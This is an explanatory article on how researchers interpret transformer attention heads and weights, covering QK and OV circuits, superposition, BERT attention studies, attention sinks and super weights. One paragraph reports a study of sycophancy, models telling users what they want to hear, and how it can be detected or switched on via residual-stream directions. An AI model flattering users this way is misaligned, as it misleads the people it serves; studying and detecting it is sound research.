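# How attention heads and weights inside language models are explained

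## How a language model moves, stores and uses information

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Most current models are transformers, which alternate attention layers, which move information between words, with MLP layers, which process each word on its own. Training sets the numbers in the model's matrices (its weights) through many small adjustments, and no engineer decides what any particular number is for. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to work that out afterwards. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compared this task to reconstructing readable source code from a compiled program, and much of the field's vocabulary for attention comes from their paper.

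### From text to prediction

Before a model predicts the word after "The cat sat", a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. These three words are common enough to be one token each, but the tokenizer splits longer or rarer strings. For example, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 receives 1776 as "1" and "776", and "interpretability" as "interpret" and "ability", according to *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a tool for viewing attention heads.

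For each token the model looks up a vector, i.e. a list of numbers, in its embedding matrix. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds to. The adding is literal. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of the field, write one layer as

$$x^{\text{mid}} = x + \text{Attn}(x), \qquad x^{\text{next}} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x^{\text{mid}})$$

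and leave out, as analyses of this kind often do, a normalisation step that rescales the vector before each read. Word order has to get in somewhere too. Older models add a position vector to the embedding; most current ones instead rotate certain vectors inside each attention head by an angle that depends on position.

Attention is the only part of the model that moves information between positions. Before the first layer, the stream at "sat" holds the embedding of "sat" and no information about the cat. An attention head can copy information from the position of "cat" into that stream, and the MLP layer at "sat" can then use both. A mask stops each position from drawing on later ones, so no information moves from "sat" back to "cat".

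The MLP layer computes $W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x)$. The first matrix turns the stream vector into a longer list of numbers, the nonlinear function $\sigma$ transforms each number (the simplest choice, ReLU, sets negative numbers to zero), and the second matrix turns the result into a vector that can be added to the stream. Each number in the longer list is a neuron, and a layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Researchers often treat these layers as key-value memories, where much of a model's factual knowledge may be stored.

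After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector at "sat" into logits, one number for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. Ideally, " on" gets one of the highest probabilities.

Each layer only adds to the vector, so the final vector is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of every head and MLP layer. The original embedding reaches this sum without passing through any layer. Elhage and colleagues point out that a transformer with zero layers could only predict the next token from the current one, so it could at best learn which pairs are common ("Obama" after "Barack"). Every larger model contains the same direct path, which adds pair statistics that the other terms miss.

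### One attention head, with numbers

A head has four weight matrices: query, key, value and output. Write $x_i$ for the stream at the position that the head is updating and $x_j$ for the stream at that position or an earlier one. The head computes

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j$$

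The $s_{ij}$ are attention scores. Softmax turns them into the attention pattern $A$, which gives the share that position $i$ draws from each position $j$, with the shares for each $i$ summing to one. (Zhang and colleagues use "attention scores" for the numbers after softmax.) The vector $h_i$ is what the head adds to the stream. The $d$ under the root is the number of dimensions in the query and key vectors, often 64 or 128. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, so each head reads from and writes to only a small part of it.

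Here is a head small enough to compute by hand, with invented numbers and $d = 2$. Suppose the stream holds (0, 1) at "The", (2, 0) at "cat" and (1, 1) at "sat". The query matrix sends any vector (a, b) to (2b, 0), the key matrix leaves it unchanged, the value matrix swaps its two entries, and the output matrix doubles the first entry. The query at "sat" is then (2, 0), and the rest follows:

| Token | Key | Query · key | Score (÷ √2) | e^score | Share | Value |
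|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.045 | (1, 0) |
| cat | (2, 0) | 4 | 2.828 | 16.92 | 0.768 | (0, 2) |
| sat | (1, 1) | 2 | 1.414 | 4.11 | 0.187 | (1, 1) |

The weighted sum of the values is 0.045 × (1, 0) + 0.768 × (0, 2) + 0.187 × (1, 1) = (0.232, 1.723). Multiplying this by the output matrix gives (0.464, 1.723). Adding that result, most of which comes from "cat", to the old vector at "sat" gives (1.464, 2.723), the input to the next part of the model.

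### The QK circuit and the OV circuit

The four matrices never act alone. Substituting the definitions of $q$, $k$ and $v$ into the formulas gives

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^{\top}\,(W_Q^{\top} W_K)\,x_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,(W_O W_V)\,x_j$$

The head's weight matrices affect its behavior only through two products. The QK circuit, $W_Q^{\top} W_K$, determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit, $W_O W_V$, determines what it copies or writes. Using these products directly gives the same computation as before in a form that is very inefficient to run but easier to understand. In the toy head, the QK circuit gives a score equal to twice the second entry at the attending position times the first entry at the source, divided by √2. The OV circuit sends (a, b) to (2b, a). These two rules describe the head completely, whereas the individual query and key vectors are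 somewhat arbitrary, since rotating both by the same angle leaves the attention scores unchanged.

Elhage and colleagues justify studying the circuits separately with a thought experiment in which they run a model once, record every attention pattern, then run it again with those patterns frozen. If the model has only attention layers, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, because the only nonlinearity was in computing the patterns. Each source position therefore makes its own contribution to the logits, and these contributions add up.

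In the toy head, doubling the vector at "cat" to (4, 0) while holding the pattern fixed adds exactly 0.768 × (0, 2) to the output. If the pattern is recomputed, the score for "cat" also doubles, and its share of the attention rises from 77% to 98%, leaving little for the other two tokens. Reversing the sign of the whole OV circuit would reverse what the head writes but leave the attention pattern unchanged. Researchers can therefore describe a head's role in two halves. Induction heads, for example, attend to whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token (the QK half) and copy it (the OV half).

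The separation between where a head attends and what it writes holds only within that head, because what it writes can change where heads in later layers attend.

### Why single parts are hard to read

A head in the first layer acts on little more than token embeddings, so a very large table of token pairs could list its attention scores. A head in any later layer reads the residual stream after other heads and MLP layers have altered it. Elhage and colleagues distinguish three ways for an earlier head to feed a later one. Its output can enter the later head's query (Q-composition) or key (K-composition), and either changes where the later head attends. It can also enter the value (V-composition), and the two heads then act like one extra "virtual" head that moves information in two steps.

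Luger and colleagues found a head in the middle layers of Claude Haiku 3.5 that attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The passage described a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had attended from the same "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit. That earlier head had added features that stand for Zambia to the activations at "a". (A feature, in this literature, is a direction in the model's activations that stands for something a person can name.) The later head's keys read those features, which explains why it attended to a token that is otherwise unrelated to "Ivory". When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention on "a" dropped from 0.87 to 0.08. When they used other African countries, the median was 0.27, so those countries usually still drew some attention to "a", but much less than Ivory Coast did.

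Heads in the same layer work in parallel and the stream receives their sum, so the rest of the model depends only on the total. Later layers receive the same input whether one head does an entire job or four heads each do a quarter of it. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* reports a controlled test of this, using small transformers trained on artificial sequences generated by several independent hidden factors. For such sequences, theory specifies exactly how the model should update its estimate of each factor. The models represented the factors in separate, orthogonal parts of the stream, but the heads did not necessarily divide the same way. Some heads served one factor, some had to combine to serve one, and some served several. A single head could look like noise even when the sum over heads carried out exactly the predicted computation.

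Whether natural language models do this is less certain. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a language model's query and key matrices into simpler learned components, and most of these have nonzero weight in every head of their layer. This is some evidence that they do, but a nonzero weight may have very little effect. Luger and colleagues suspect that some attention behaviours exist only across several heads, but say they know of no confirmed example in a real large model.

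### Superposition

The stream has limited room for separate features. A space with 1,000 dimensions has only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably has use for many more features than that. Elhage and colleagues also note that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in earlier layers already outnumber the stream's dimensions a hundred to one. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions, so that their directions overlap.

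In the best-known demonstration, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022, *Toy Models of Superposition*) trained a tiny network to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. The network kept only the two most important features when all five were active most of the time, but began to store more of them, in overlapping directions, when they were rarely active. The overlap causes interference, so a readout along one direction also picks up some of the neighbouring features.

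Superposition depends on how rarely the features that share a space are active together. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows why with three feature directions in a plane, 120° apart, so that the inner product of any two is −½. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, reading along the three directions gives 1, −½ and −½. A ReLU sets the negative numbers to zero, which recovers all three feature values exactly from two dimensions. If all three features are equally active, their vectors cancel to (0, 0), and no decoder can distinguish this from an input on which none is active.

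A head or neuron is polysemantic if it does several unrelated things. Polysemantic neurons are common. The LessWrong essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a 2020 count by Geva and colleagues, in which neurons of a small language model responded to 3.6 identifiable patterns on average. Shi and colleagues show that polysemanticity does not imply superposition, although people often treat the two as the same. If two features each have their own neuron and both directions are rotated by 45°, each neuron responds to both features, so both neurons are polysemantic. But this is not superposition, because there are still only two directions in two dimensions, they are still at right angles, and undoing the rotation recovers the original arrangement.

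Researchers usually separate overlapping features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to express a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. It approximates an activation $z$ as $b + \sum_i f_i d_i$, where $b$ is a constant vector, the $d_i$ are the dictionary's directions, and the $f_i$ are their strengths, all but a few of which are zero on any given input.

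### Heads with several jobs

In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to examine all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with roughly 100 million parameters. For each head, they took the ten dictionary features most attributable to it and judged by eye whether those features belonged together. The features belonged together in only 14 heads, so they estimate that about 90% of the heads do at least two different things.

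The figure depends a good deal on how strict the test is. Another eight heads failed because of one or two stray features. Head 10 of layer 5 failed because its features track unrelated topics, although one could reasonably call it a general "context" head with a single role. The true share of heads with more than one role could also be higher, because ten related features are weak proof that a head does nothing else. For anyone who distrusts the dictionary, I think the check that Kissane and colleagues ran without it is more convincing.

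They built separate test sets for two tasks that had shown up among the features of head 2 in layer 10: copying a digit from earlier in the text (as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8") and completing the random-looking string at the end of a web address. Removing that head hurt performance on both tasks more than removing any other head in the layer.

Luger and colleagues describe an even tidier case, an early head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had studied for its role in tracking the width of a line of text. The head attends from one newline to the previous one, which this role requires. It also attends from the second part of a split year to the first (from "776" to "1" in 1776), and between the fragments of long words. These three behaviours account for most of what the head does on ordinary text, and its queries, keys and outputs form separate clusters for each behaviour.

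An attention head can do unrelated jobs that later layers can still tell apart, because its output can vary in as many independent directions as the head has dimensions. The toy head above writes (2, 0) when it attends only to "The" and (0, 2) when it attends only to "cat", so a later part that reads just the first entry detects "The" but not "cat". A neuron, by contrast, always adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the stream. If it is active for both legal language and recipes, later layers receive the same vector in both cases and can distinguish them only by the activity of other neurons.

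Luger and colleagues conclude that a head can be polysemantic without superposition, while a polysemantic neuron needs other neurons to disambiguate it, "and that is superposition by definition". That last claim depends on how superposition is defined. Under the stricter definition that Shi and colleagues use, the pair of rotated neurons is a counterexample, because each needs the other but no directions overlap. The contrast between heads and neurons holds under either definition, since only a head can keep its meanings apart on its own. Luger and colleagues have not determined which kind of polysemanticity the line-width head has.

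### What an explanation of a head must answer

A complete explanation of an attention head has to cover where the head attends and why, what it writes, what later parts of the model do with that output, and which inputs the explanation holds for.

An attention pattern shows where a head attends, but not why it attends there or what it writes. Where it attends depends on the QK circuit and on what earlier layers have put into the stream, as with the "a" that carried information about Zambia. A head can put nearly all its attention on a token whose vector the OV circuit maps to almost nothing. A vector in the stream also has no effect until a later component reads it. Some of what heads write may not last long, since Elhage and colleagues saw hints that certain neurons and heads clear out information by writing its negative.

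The range of inputs is the easiest of the four to neglect, because researchers usually find a head while studying one narrow task. The features behind the line-width head's year behaviour suggested that it covers every year from 1000 to 1999. When Luger and colleagues varied the year in a fixed prompt, strong attention stopped at 1986, which neither the patterns nor the features had shown. Another of their heads was known for picking out the answer to multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts that activated it most contained such a question. Its role seems to be broader, repeating whatever content the model has marked as relevant.

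A rule can fit almost all the inputs designed to test it and still describe only part of what a head does. To test the head behind the "Ivory" example, Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences of the form "these five cities are all in this country", with one foreign city in each list. In 98% of them, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. On ordinary text, the same rule fits some examples but clearly fails on others.

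### Contents and processing

All four questions are about processing, the steps by which a model gets from its input to its output. Many researchers instead study what a representation contains, for example whether one can read from the stream at "sat" that the subject is singular. The standard method is a probe, a small classifier trained on the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not how it got there or whether the model uses it.

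A failed probe also doesn't prove that the information is absent. Shi and colleagues describe two on-or-off features that share one dimension, which stores the first minus the second. The best linear readout recovers at most half of the variance of either feature, but a readout with a ReLU recovers nearly all of it once the features are rare enough.

One survey sorts claims about a feature into six levels. The weakest claim is that the activations carry some information about the feature. The second is that a stated type of decoder can read it accurately, and the third is that a method has found the feature's actual direction. The next two require running the model to test whether replacing the activations with a reconstruction preserves the model's behaviour, and whether changing the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway. The strongest claim is that the account correctly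 predicts what the model will do in situations that nobody used to build it. Success at one level does not guarantee success at the others; for example, a substitute can preserve a model's behaviour but compute it in a different way.

*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) examines three modes of sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they would like to hear. One mode, labelled SI, has the most compact representation, since injecting a few directions into the residual stream reproduces nearly all of the behaviour. Yet no attention head is dedicated to SI. The model computes it through heads that all three modes share and general-purpose heads in the early layers. Someone who found those directions could therefore detect this kind of sycophancy and switch it on without knowing how the model computes it.

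## What can be learned from where heads attend

A head's attention pattern is the easiest evidence about it to collect. Anyone who can run a model can record how much attention the head gives each word and draw the results as lines between words. Early studies of transformer heads relied heavily on these drawings.

### Grammar in BERT's heads

*What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) examined BERT, a Google model that learns by filling in blanked-out words. BERT's attention has no mask, so a position can draw on later words as well as earlier ones. The researchers ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages through its 144 heads. Some heads attended mostly according to position. Four put more than half of their attention on the previous token, and five put more than half on the next one.

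To look for grammar, researchers treated each head as a ready-made classifier that takes a word and returns the other word it attends to most. They scored the answers on newspaper sentences with hand-labelled grammar and compared the results with a rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance from the input word.

| Relation | Best head | Fixed-distance rule |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner to its noun ("the" → "cat") | 94.3% | 51.7% |
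| Direct object to its verb | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Particle to its verb ("up" → "give") | 99.1% | 91.4% |
| Noun modifier to its noun | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| All relations together | 34.5% | 26.3% |

The particle head has the highest score in the table, but always picking the previous word would achieve most of that score. The direct-object head is much more impressive, because picking the word at any one fixed distance gets less than half of its cases right. No single head handles grammar as a whole. Another head linked a mention of a person or thing to an earlier mention of the same one 65% of the time, compared with 69% for a hand-written set of rules.

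These accuracies show that a head's attention pattern lines up with a grammatical relation, but not that BERT uses the relation. Clark and colleagues did test for use in one case, BERT's oddly heavy attention to the separator token that ends each passage in its input. This token makes up about one token in 64, but it received over half of all attention in layers 6 to 10.

Clark et al. suspected that heads attend to the separator token when their function does not apply. In the direct-object head, for example, objects attend to their verbs, while words that are not nouns mostly attend to the separator. To check, they computed how much a small change in each attention weight would change BERT's prediction error. From layer 5 onward, the effect was close to zero for attention to the separator, so BERT's output hardly depended on it, even though it made up more than half of the attention.

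### Is attention an explanation?

Around the same time, it was common to explain a classifier's decision by highlighting the words that received the most attention. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether those words were responsible for the decision. Most of their classifiers used an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word (here in both directions) and produces a vector $h_t$ for each word. A single attention layer then averages these vectors, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction:

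$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big)$$

They first compared each word's share $\alpha_t$ with two other measures of its importance: the gradient, which is how strongly the output responds to a small change in the word, and the change in output when the word is deleted. Agreement was weak. The rank correlation between attention and gradients, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, averaged 0.44 on negative film reviews and 0.07 on posts about baseball. When they replaced the LSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately, these averages rose to 0.67 and 0.79.

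Then they kept the vectors $h_t$ fixed and changed the attention shares. Randomly shuffling the shares often made little difference to the output. For each text, they also searched for the pattern that differed most from the original while moving the output by no more than 0.01. For many texts, they found one that differed almost as much as possible. In one negative review, the original pattern highlighted "waste" and the constructed one highlighted "was", but the output stayed at 0.01. There were exceptions, such as hospital records that did point to diabetes, where moving attention away from the words that indicated it changed the prediction.

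Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that no model had produced these alternative patterns. Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the parameters that compute them and fitted a new pattern to each text. A film review of average length has 179 attention weights to adjust and only one output to preserve, so it would be surprising if a search for an alternative pattern failed. Wiegreffe and Pinter also thought that a prediction could have a second explanation without the first being false.

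In the first of four tests of their own, they forced the attention to be uniform. On two news-classification tasks, this lowered F1 (a score that combines precision and recall, with 1 as perfect) by less than 0.01, so those tasks barely needed attention and could not provide evidence about it. Next, they retrained the same model from eight random starting points to see how much attention patterns vary from that alone. The patterns varied a lot for records without diabetes, so constructing a very different pattern for those records is less remarkable.

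For the third test, they trained a complete second model to match the first model's predictions on all texts while making its attention as different as possible. This worked, although the attention patterns were less extreme than those from the text-by-text search. On film reviews, the second model's attention clearly differed from the original's, but it scored 0.906 to the original's 0.902.

Finally, they gave each pattern to a simpler network that processes each word in isolation and cannot set its own attention. If the alternative patterns were as good as the originals, they should have helped this network just as much.

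| Pattern given to the simple network | Diabetes (F1) | Film reviews (F1) | Anemia (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.863 | 0.873 |
| From the original model | 0.753 | 0.905 | 0.931 |
| From the second model | 0.503 | 0.700 | 0.932 |

On film reviews, the alternative patterns did worse than no pattern at all, so the original attention did carry information about which words matter. The anemia result was an exception, partly because the second model's patterns there stayed closer to the original. But Wiegreffe and Pinter also confirmed the central claim against using attention as an explanation, that a model can reach the same predictions with different attention. They advised caution to anyone who wants one true account of a decision from attention alone.

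Neither experiment settles the matter for transformers. An LSTM carries information between words before its attention layer acts, so the vector at "was" may well contain much of what the model read at "waste". Correlations were much higher for the encoder without such mixing, which supports this reading. In a transformer, information moves between positions only through attention, and changing the pattern in an early layer changes the input to every later layer. But a transformer's vectors are also mixed after the first layer, so attention to a position in a later layer is not the same as attention to the word there.

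Jain and Wallace asked which words caused a prediction, whereas someone who studies a single head usually wants to know which positions it draws from. The attention pattern shows this by definition, but it doesn't show how much the head takes from each position.

### The length of what a head moves

Researchers later proposed many ways to make attention a better explanation of a model's decisions. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) summarises an experiment by Serrano and Smith, who removed words and measured how soon the model's decision changed. Multiplying attention by its gradient ranked the important words better than attention alone. *Order in the Court* (2021), which compares explanation methods, lists other proposals, including training attention to be sparse and accounting for the size of the vectors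 that a head moves.

That last repair comes from Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, and it applies directly to transformers. A head's output is a sum of vectors $\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$, where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the share of attention and $f(x_j)$ is the source vector after the OV circuit has acted on it (plus a constant in BERT's case). They proposed measuring the length of the whole term,

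$$\lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert = \alpha_{ij}\,\lVert f(x_j) \rVert,$$

instead of the share alone. If a head puts 0.9 of its attention on a token whose transformed vector has length 0.1, that token contributes a vector of length 0.09. Another token with the remaining 0.1 and a vector of length 2 contributes 0.2, more than twice as much.

With the correction, the separator contributes little in BERT, even though it receives a lot of attention. Across heads and passages, its share of attention and the length of its transformed vector had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the vector tended to be short where the share was large. For ordinary tokens the correlation was −0.06. The separator's small contribution agrees with the gradient test and makes the idea of an idle head more concrete. Common words also had short vectors. A word's frequency rank correlated with the length of its vector at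 0.75, but with its share of attention at only 0.06. BERT's heads therefore reduce the contribution of frequent words mainly through shorter transformed vectors, which an attention map does not show.

Length is still an incomplete measure. Two long vectors in opposite directions cancel, and a long vector has an effect only if a later layer uses its direction.

### Attention sinks

In most current language models, the first token of the text plays a role like that of BERT's separator, and many heads give it a large part of their attention whatever word it is. Such a token is called an attention sink. A head's attention shares must sum to one, so the head has to put its attention somewhere even when it has nothing useful to attend to, and the first token is the only one available to every position.

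*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) explains how a model marks out this token. The mechanism depends on massive activations, a few entries of the residual stream that reach thousands of times their normal size at one or a few positions. The paper's account, which is most detailed for Meta's Llama 2 7B, has four steps.

1. The first token can attend only to itself, so its share is always 1 in every head. Attention then amounts to multiplying its vector by one fixed matrix, whatever the rest of the text. In the early layers this pushes the vector toward a particular direction $s$. Over 98% of the vocabulary in every model tested produced a massive activation when placed first.
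2. An early MLP layer (the second, in Llama 2 7B) amplifies that direction. MLP layers in these models multiply two linear readings of the same input, so for an affected entry $k$ of the stream the output is roughly $\lambda_k (s \cdot \tilde{x})^2$, where $\tilde{x}$ is the rescaled input and $\lambda_k$ is very large. Twice the alignment gives four times the output.
3. Because layers only add to the stream, the huge values stay there. Later layers add amounts a hundred to a thousand times smaller, until one or a few layers near the end write the opposite values and cancel them.
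4. Before each attention layer reads the stream, normalisation divides the vector by its length. The huge entries dominate the length, so everything else shrinks to almost nothing.

An example with invented numbers makes the last step easier to see. If a stream has 4,096 dimensions and every entry is 1, its length is 64, and normalisation, which divides by the length and multiplies by 64, leaves it unchanged. If one entry is then raised to 1,000, the length becomes about 1,002, and normalisation turns that entry into about 63.9 and each of the others into about 0.064. This nearly erases the information the vector held about its own word, so the head receives practically the same input in every text. The resulting key is also nearly constant, and a head can learn queries that give it a high score by default.

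Periods and newlines sometimes become sinks as well. Sun and colleagues think this happens in much the same way, because in certain early heads these tokens attend mostly to themselves. Wang et al. (2025), in *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models*, found that the computation differs between first tokens and later ones, so the two accounts may conflict on how much of the mechanism is shared.

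### One weight out of billions

The amplification in the second step can depend on a single number. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) traces massive activations to individual entries, which it calls super weights, in the matrix that carries an MLP layer's output back into the stream. Sun and colleagues likewise found a few abnormally large entries in that matrix, each connecting one neuron to one of the affected dimensions.

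Deleting one super weight can destroy a model's ability to write text. Yu and colleagues report that perplexity rose by three orders of magnitude and that accuracy on standard tests fell to the level of guessing. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better. According to *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Graphcore Research's summary of the paper, super weights normally lower the probability of very common tokens such as "the" and the period.

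A weight's size alone does not identify it as a super weight. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirms the super-weight effect in two OLMo models, but zeroing the largest weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-9B-it did no harm. The largest in the Qwen model was 1.20, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B. Those Qwen and Gemma models could still have a critical weight elsewhere, and Sun and colleagues did find massive activations in larger Qwen2.5 models.

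Researchers still disagree about what causes massive activations. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also finds that they appear abruptly in one layer, and attributes them to that layer's normalisation and weights. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) traces them to a single entry of the MLP layer's input, which triggers them once it passes a threshold. It also reports that an explanation from earlier in 2026 depends on a condition that holds in only a few models. It seems fairly well established that a trigger produces massive activations through an MLP layer, but the trigger may differ between model families.

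### Sinks without spikes

To test whether sinks need massive activations, Sun and colleagues trained a series of 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, changing one design choice at a time. Their sink ratio measures how widespread sinks are among the heads.

| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
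| A bounded function of each entry instead of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Heads with 8 dimensions instead of 128 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |

The second and third models have nearly normal activations and at least as many sinks, so heads can single out the first token without massive activations. The fourth supports a geometric explanation, since a head with only 8 dimensions has little room to keep the sink's key apart from all the others. These results are consistent with the damage caused by deleting a super weight. A model trained without massive activations can learn another method, but Yu and colleagues removed the method from models that already depended on it.

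The best evidence for why sinks exist comes from experiments with gated attention, which Qiu and colleagues proposed in 2025. A gate multiplies a head's output by a number computed from the current stream vector, so the model can reduce that output directly. When Sun and colleagues added a gate to each head, the sinks and massive activations disappeared, and perplexity hardly changed. Gates that depended only on the token's position or identity left strong sinks in place. These results are expected if heads use the first token to reduce their output when the context contains little that is relevant to them.

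A bright column at the first token of an attention map is poor evidence that the first word is important to the model's output. It is often better to read the brightness as a measure of how inactive the head is.

### Heads over ordinary text

An attention map of one sentence can also mislead because the pattern it shows may be particular to that sentence. HeadVis, which Luger and colleagues at Anthropic published in May 2026, displays a head's behaviour over a large sample of ordinary text. It starts with a scatter plot of all the heads in a model, where users can pick out heads with extreme values of some measure. For each head, it then displays the passages with the strongest attention, the tokens that most often send and receive attention, and the features that contribute most to any particular attention score.

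The line-width head in Claude Haiku 3.5 has separate behaviours for newlines, split years and long words. It was a fairly easy case because each behaviour is visible in the tokens. Luger and colleagues found separate clusters in the head's queries, keys and outputs. They took the token pairs with the largest outputs, measured much as Kobayashi and colleagues had proposed, and plotted the queries, keys and outputs separately, each along the few directions in which they varied most.

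They treat such plots as a source of hypotheses, because behaviours can differ in a direction that doesn't affect the attention score. A stronger test, which they have not done, would be to build three heads that each do one job and together reproduce the original. Ordinary text suggested a rule that was slightly too broad even for the years, the clearest of the three behaviours, as the cut-off at 1986 showed.

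Patterns became much less informative in the middle layers. For the head behind the "Ivory Coast" example, the top tokens were mostly places, with some people and teams. In one passage it attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", the team he is best known for playing for. This suggested that the head avoids pairs that belong together. In sentences written to test the idea, it attended from "Madrid" to Messi, who never played there, rather than Modrić, who did, and from "Europe" to the only non-European country in a list.

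The 185 sentences about cities bore this out, and Luger and colleagues then looked for the cause in the head's queries and keys. They computed a query for each country and a key for each city, subtracted each set's average, and compared the queries with the keys by cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. A country's query had a mean similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and +0.01 with those of foreign cities. In the residual stream, before the query and key matrices act, a country and its own cities have a similarity of +0.17, so the head's weights turn a positive similarity into a negative one.

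The head gives the country's own cities below-average scores, while foreign cities score about the same as an average city. The foreign city receives the attention because softmax makes the weights sum to one, so lower scores for the other cities raise its weight. Someone who saw only the attention map would probably miss this and conclude that the head gives a high score to the odd one out.

### Competition between tokens

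An attention pattern shows each token's share of a head's attention, so it can hide the head's preference for one token when another scores higher. Luger and colleagues note that a head could follow the rule "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B" by scoring A higher than B. If A scores 6, B scores 3 and five other tokens score 0, A gets 94% of the attention and B gets under 5%, so B looks irrelevant. If A is removed, B's share rises to 80%. Luger and colleagues do not know how often real heads work this way, because they have so far analysed only one pair of tokens at a time.

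Attention patterns can also be nearly the same when the behaviour is different. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies cases where a language model is told not to use a certain word and sometimes uses it anyway. Where the word was a very likely answer, the share of attention on its mention in the instruction was 0.011 when the model used the word and 0.012 when it avoided it. The share on "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. These are averages over all heads, so they could hide differences in a few heads, but the overall amount of attention to the instruction did not indicate whether the model would follow it.

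## Reading a head's function from its weight matrices

A head's attention patterns change with every text, but its weights stay the same once training ends. In principle, the QK and OV circuits therefore determine what the head would do with any input, including inputs nobody has tried. But both circuits are hard to interpret because they are grids of unlabelled numbers, and their rows and columns correspond to dimensions of the residual stream, which usually mean nothing individually.

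### Tables of tokens

Tokens do mean something, and in a small enough model a head's weights can be rewritten in terms of them. Elhage and colleagues did this for a transformer with a single attention layer and no MLP layers. The head in such a model reads token embeddings directly, and its output goes straight to the unembedding. Multiplying through by the embedding matrix $W_E$ and the unembedding matrix $W_U$ gives two tables:

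$$T_{QK} = W_E^{\top}\,(W_Q^{\top} W_K)\,W_E, \qquad T_{OV} = W_U\,(W_O W_V)\,W_E$$

The matrices $T_{QK}$ and $T_{OV}$ both have one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary. An entry of $T_{QK}$ is the attention score that one token gives another, ignoring position. An entry of $T_{OV}$ is how much full attention to one token raises the logit of another.

Together, the tables give rules that relate an earlier token, the current token and the next token. For example, when "Israel" appears earlier in the text and the current token is "K", one head makes the next token more likely to be "nes", as in "Knesset". Other rules come from quirks of the tokenizer, which treats "Ralph" as a single token after a space but splits it into "R" and "alph" at the start of a paragraph. Some heads attend from "R" back to an earlier " Ralph" and predict "alph".

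The tables also explain some odd mistakes. A head that attends to "keep" from both "in" and "at" can make "mind" and "bay" more likely to come next, which gives "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". But the head's output depends only on "keep", so it also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries. An entry near zero may mean only that another head already does the job for that pair of tokens. Scores in $T_{QK}$ can't be compared across different attending tokens. Elhage and colleagues compare understanding this model to understanding a giant linear regression, since every part of the algorithm can be understood but the whole is too large for anyone to keep in mind at once.

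### A test for copying

Many of the largest entries in these tables describe copying, where attending to a token raises the logit of that same token. To detect copying without reading billions of entries, Elhage and colleagues used the eigenvalues of $T_{OV}$. An eigenvector of $T_{OV}$ is a vector $v$ that the matrix only rescales, so that $T_{OV}v = \lambda v$, where the number $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue. Each $v$ is a weighted combination of tokens, such as plural words with positive weights and singular words with negative ones. If $\lambda$ is positive, attending to that combination raises the logits of the same combination.

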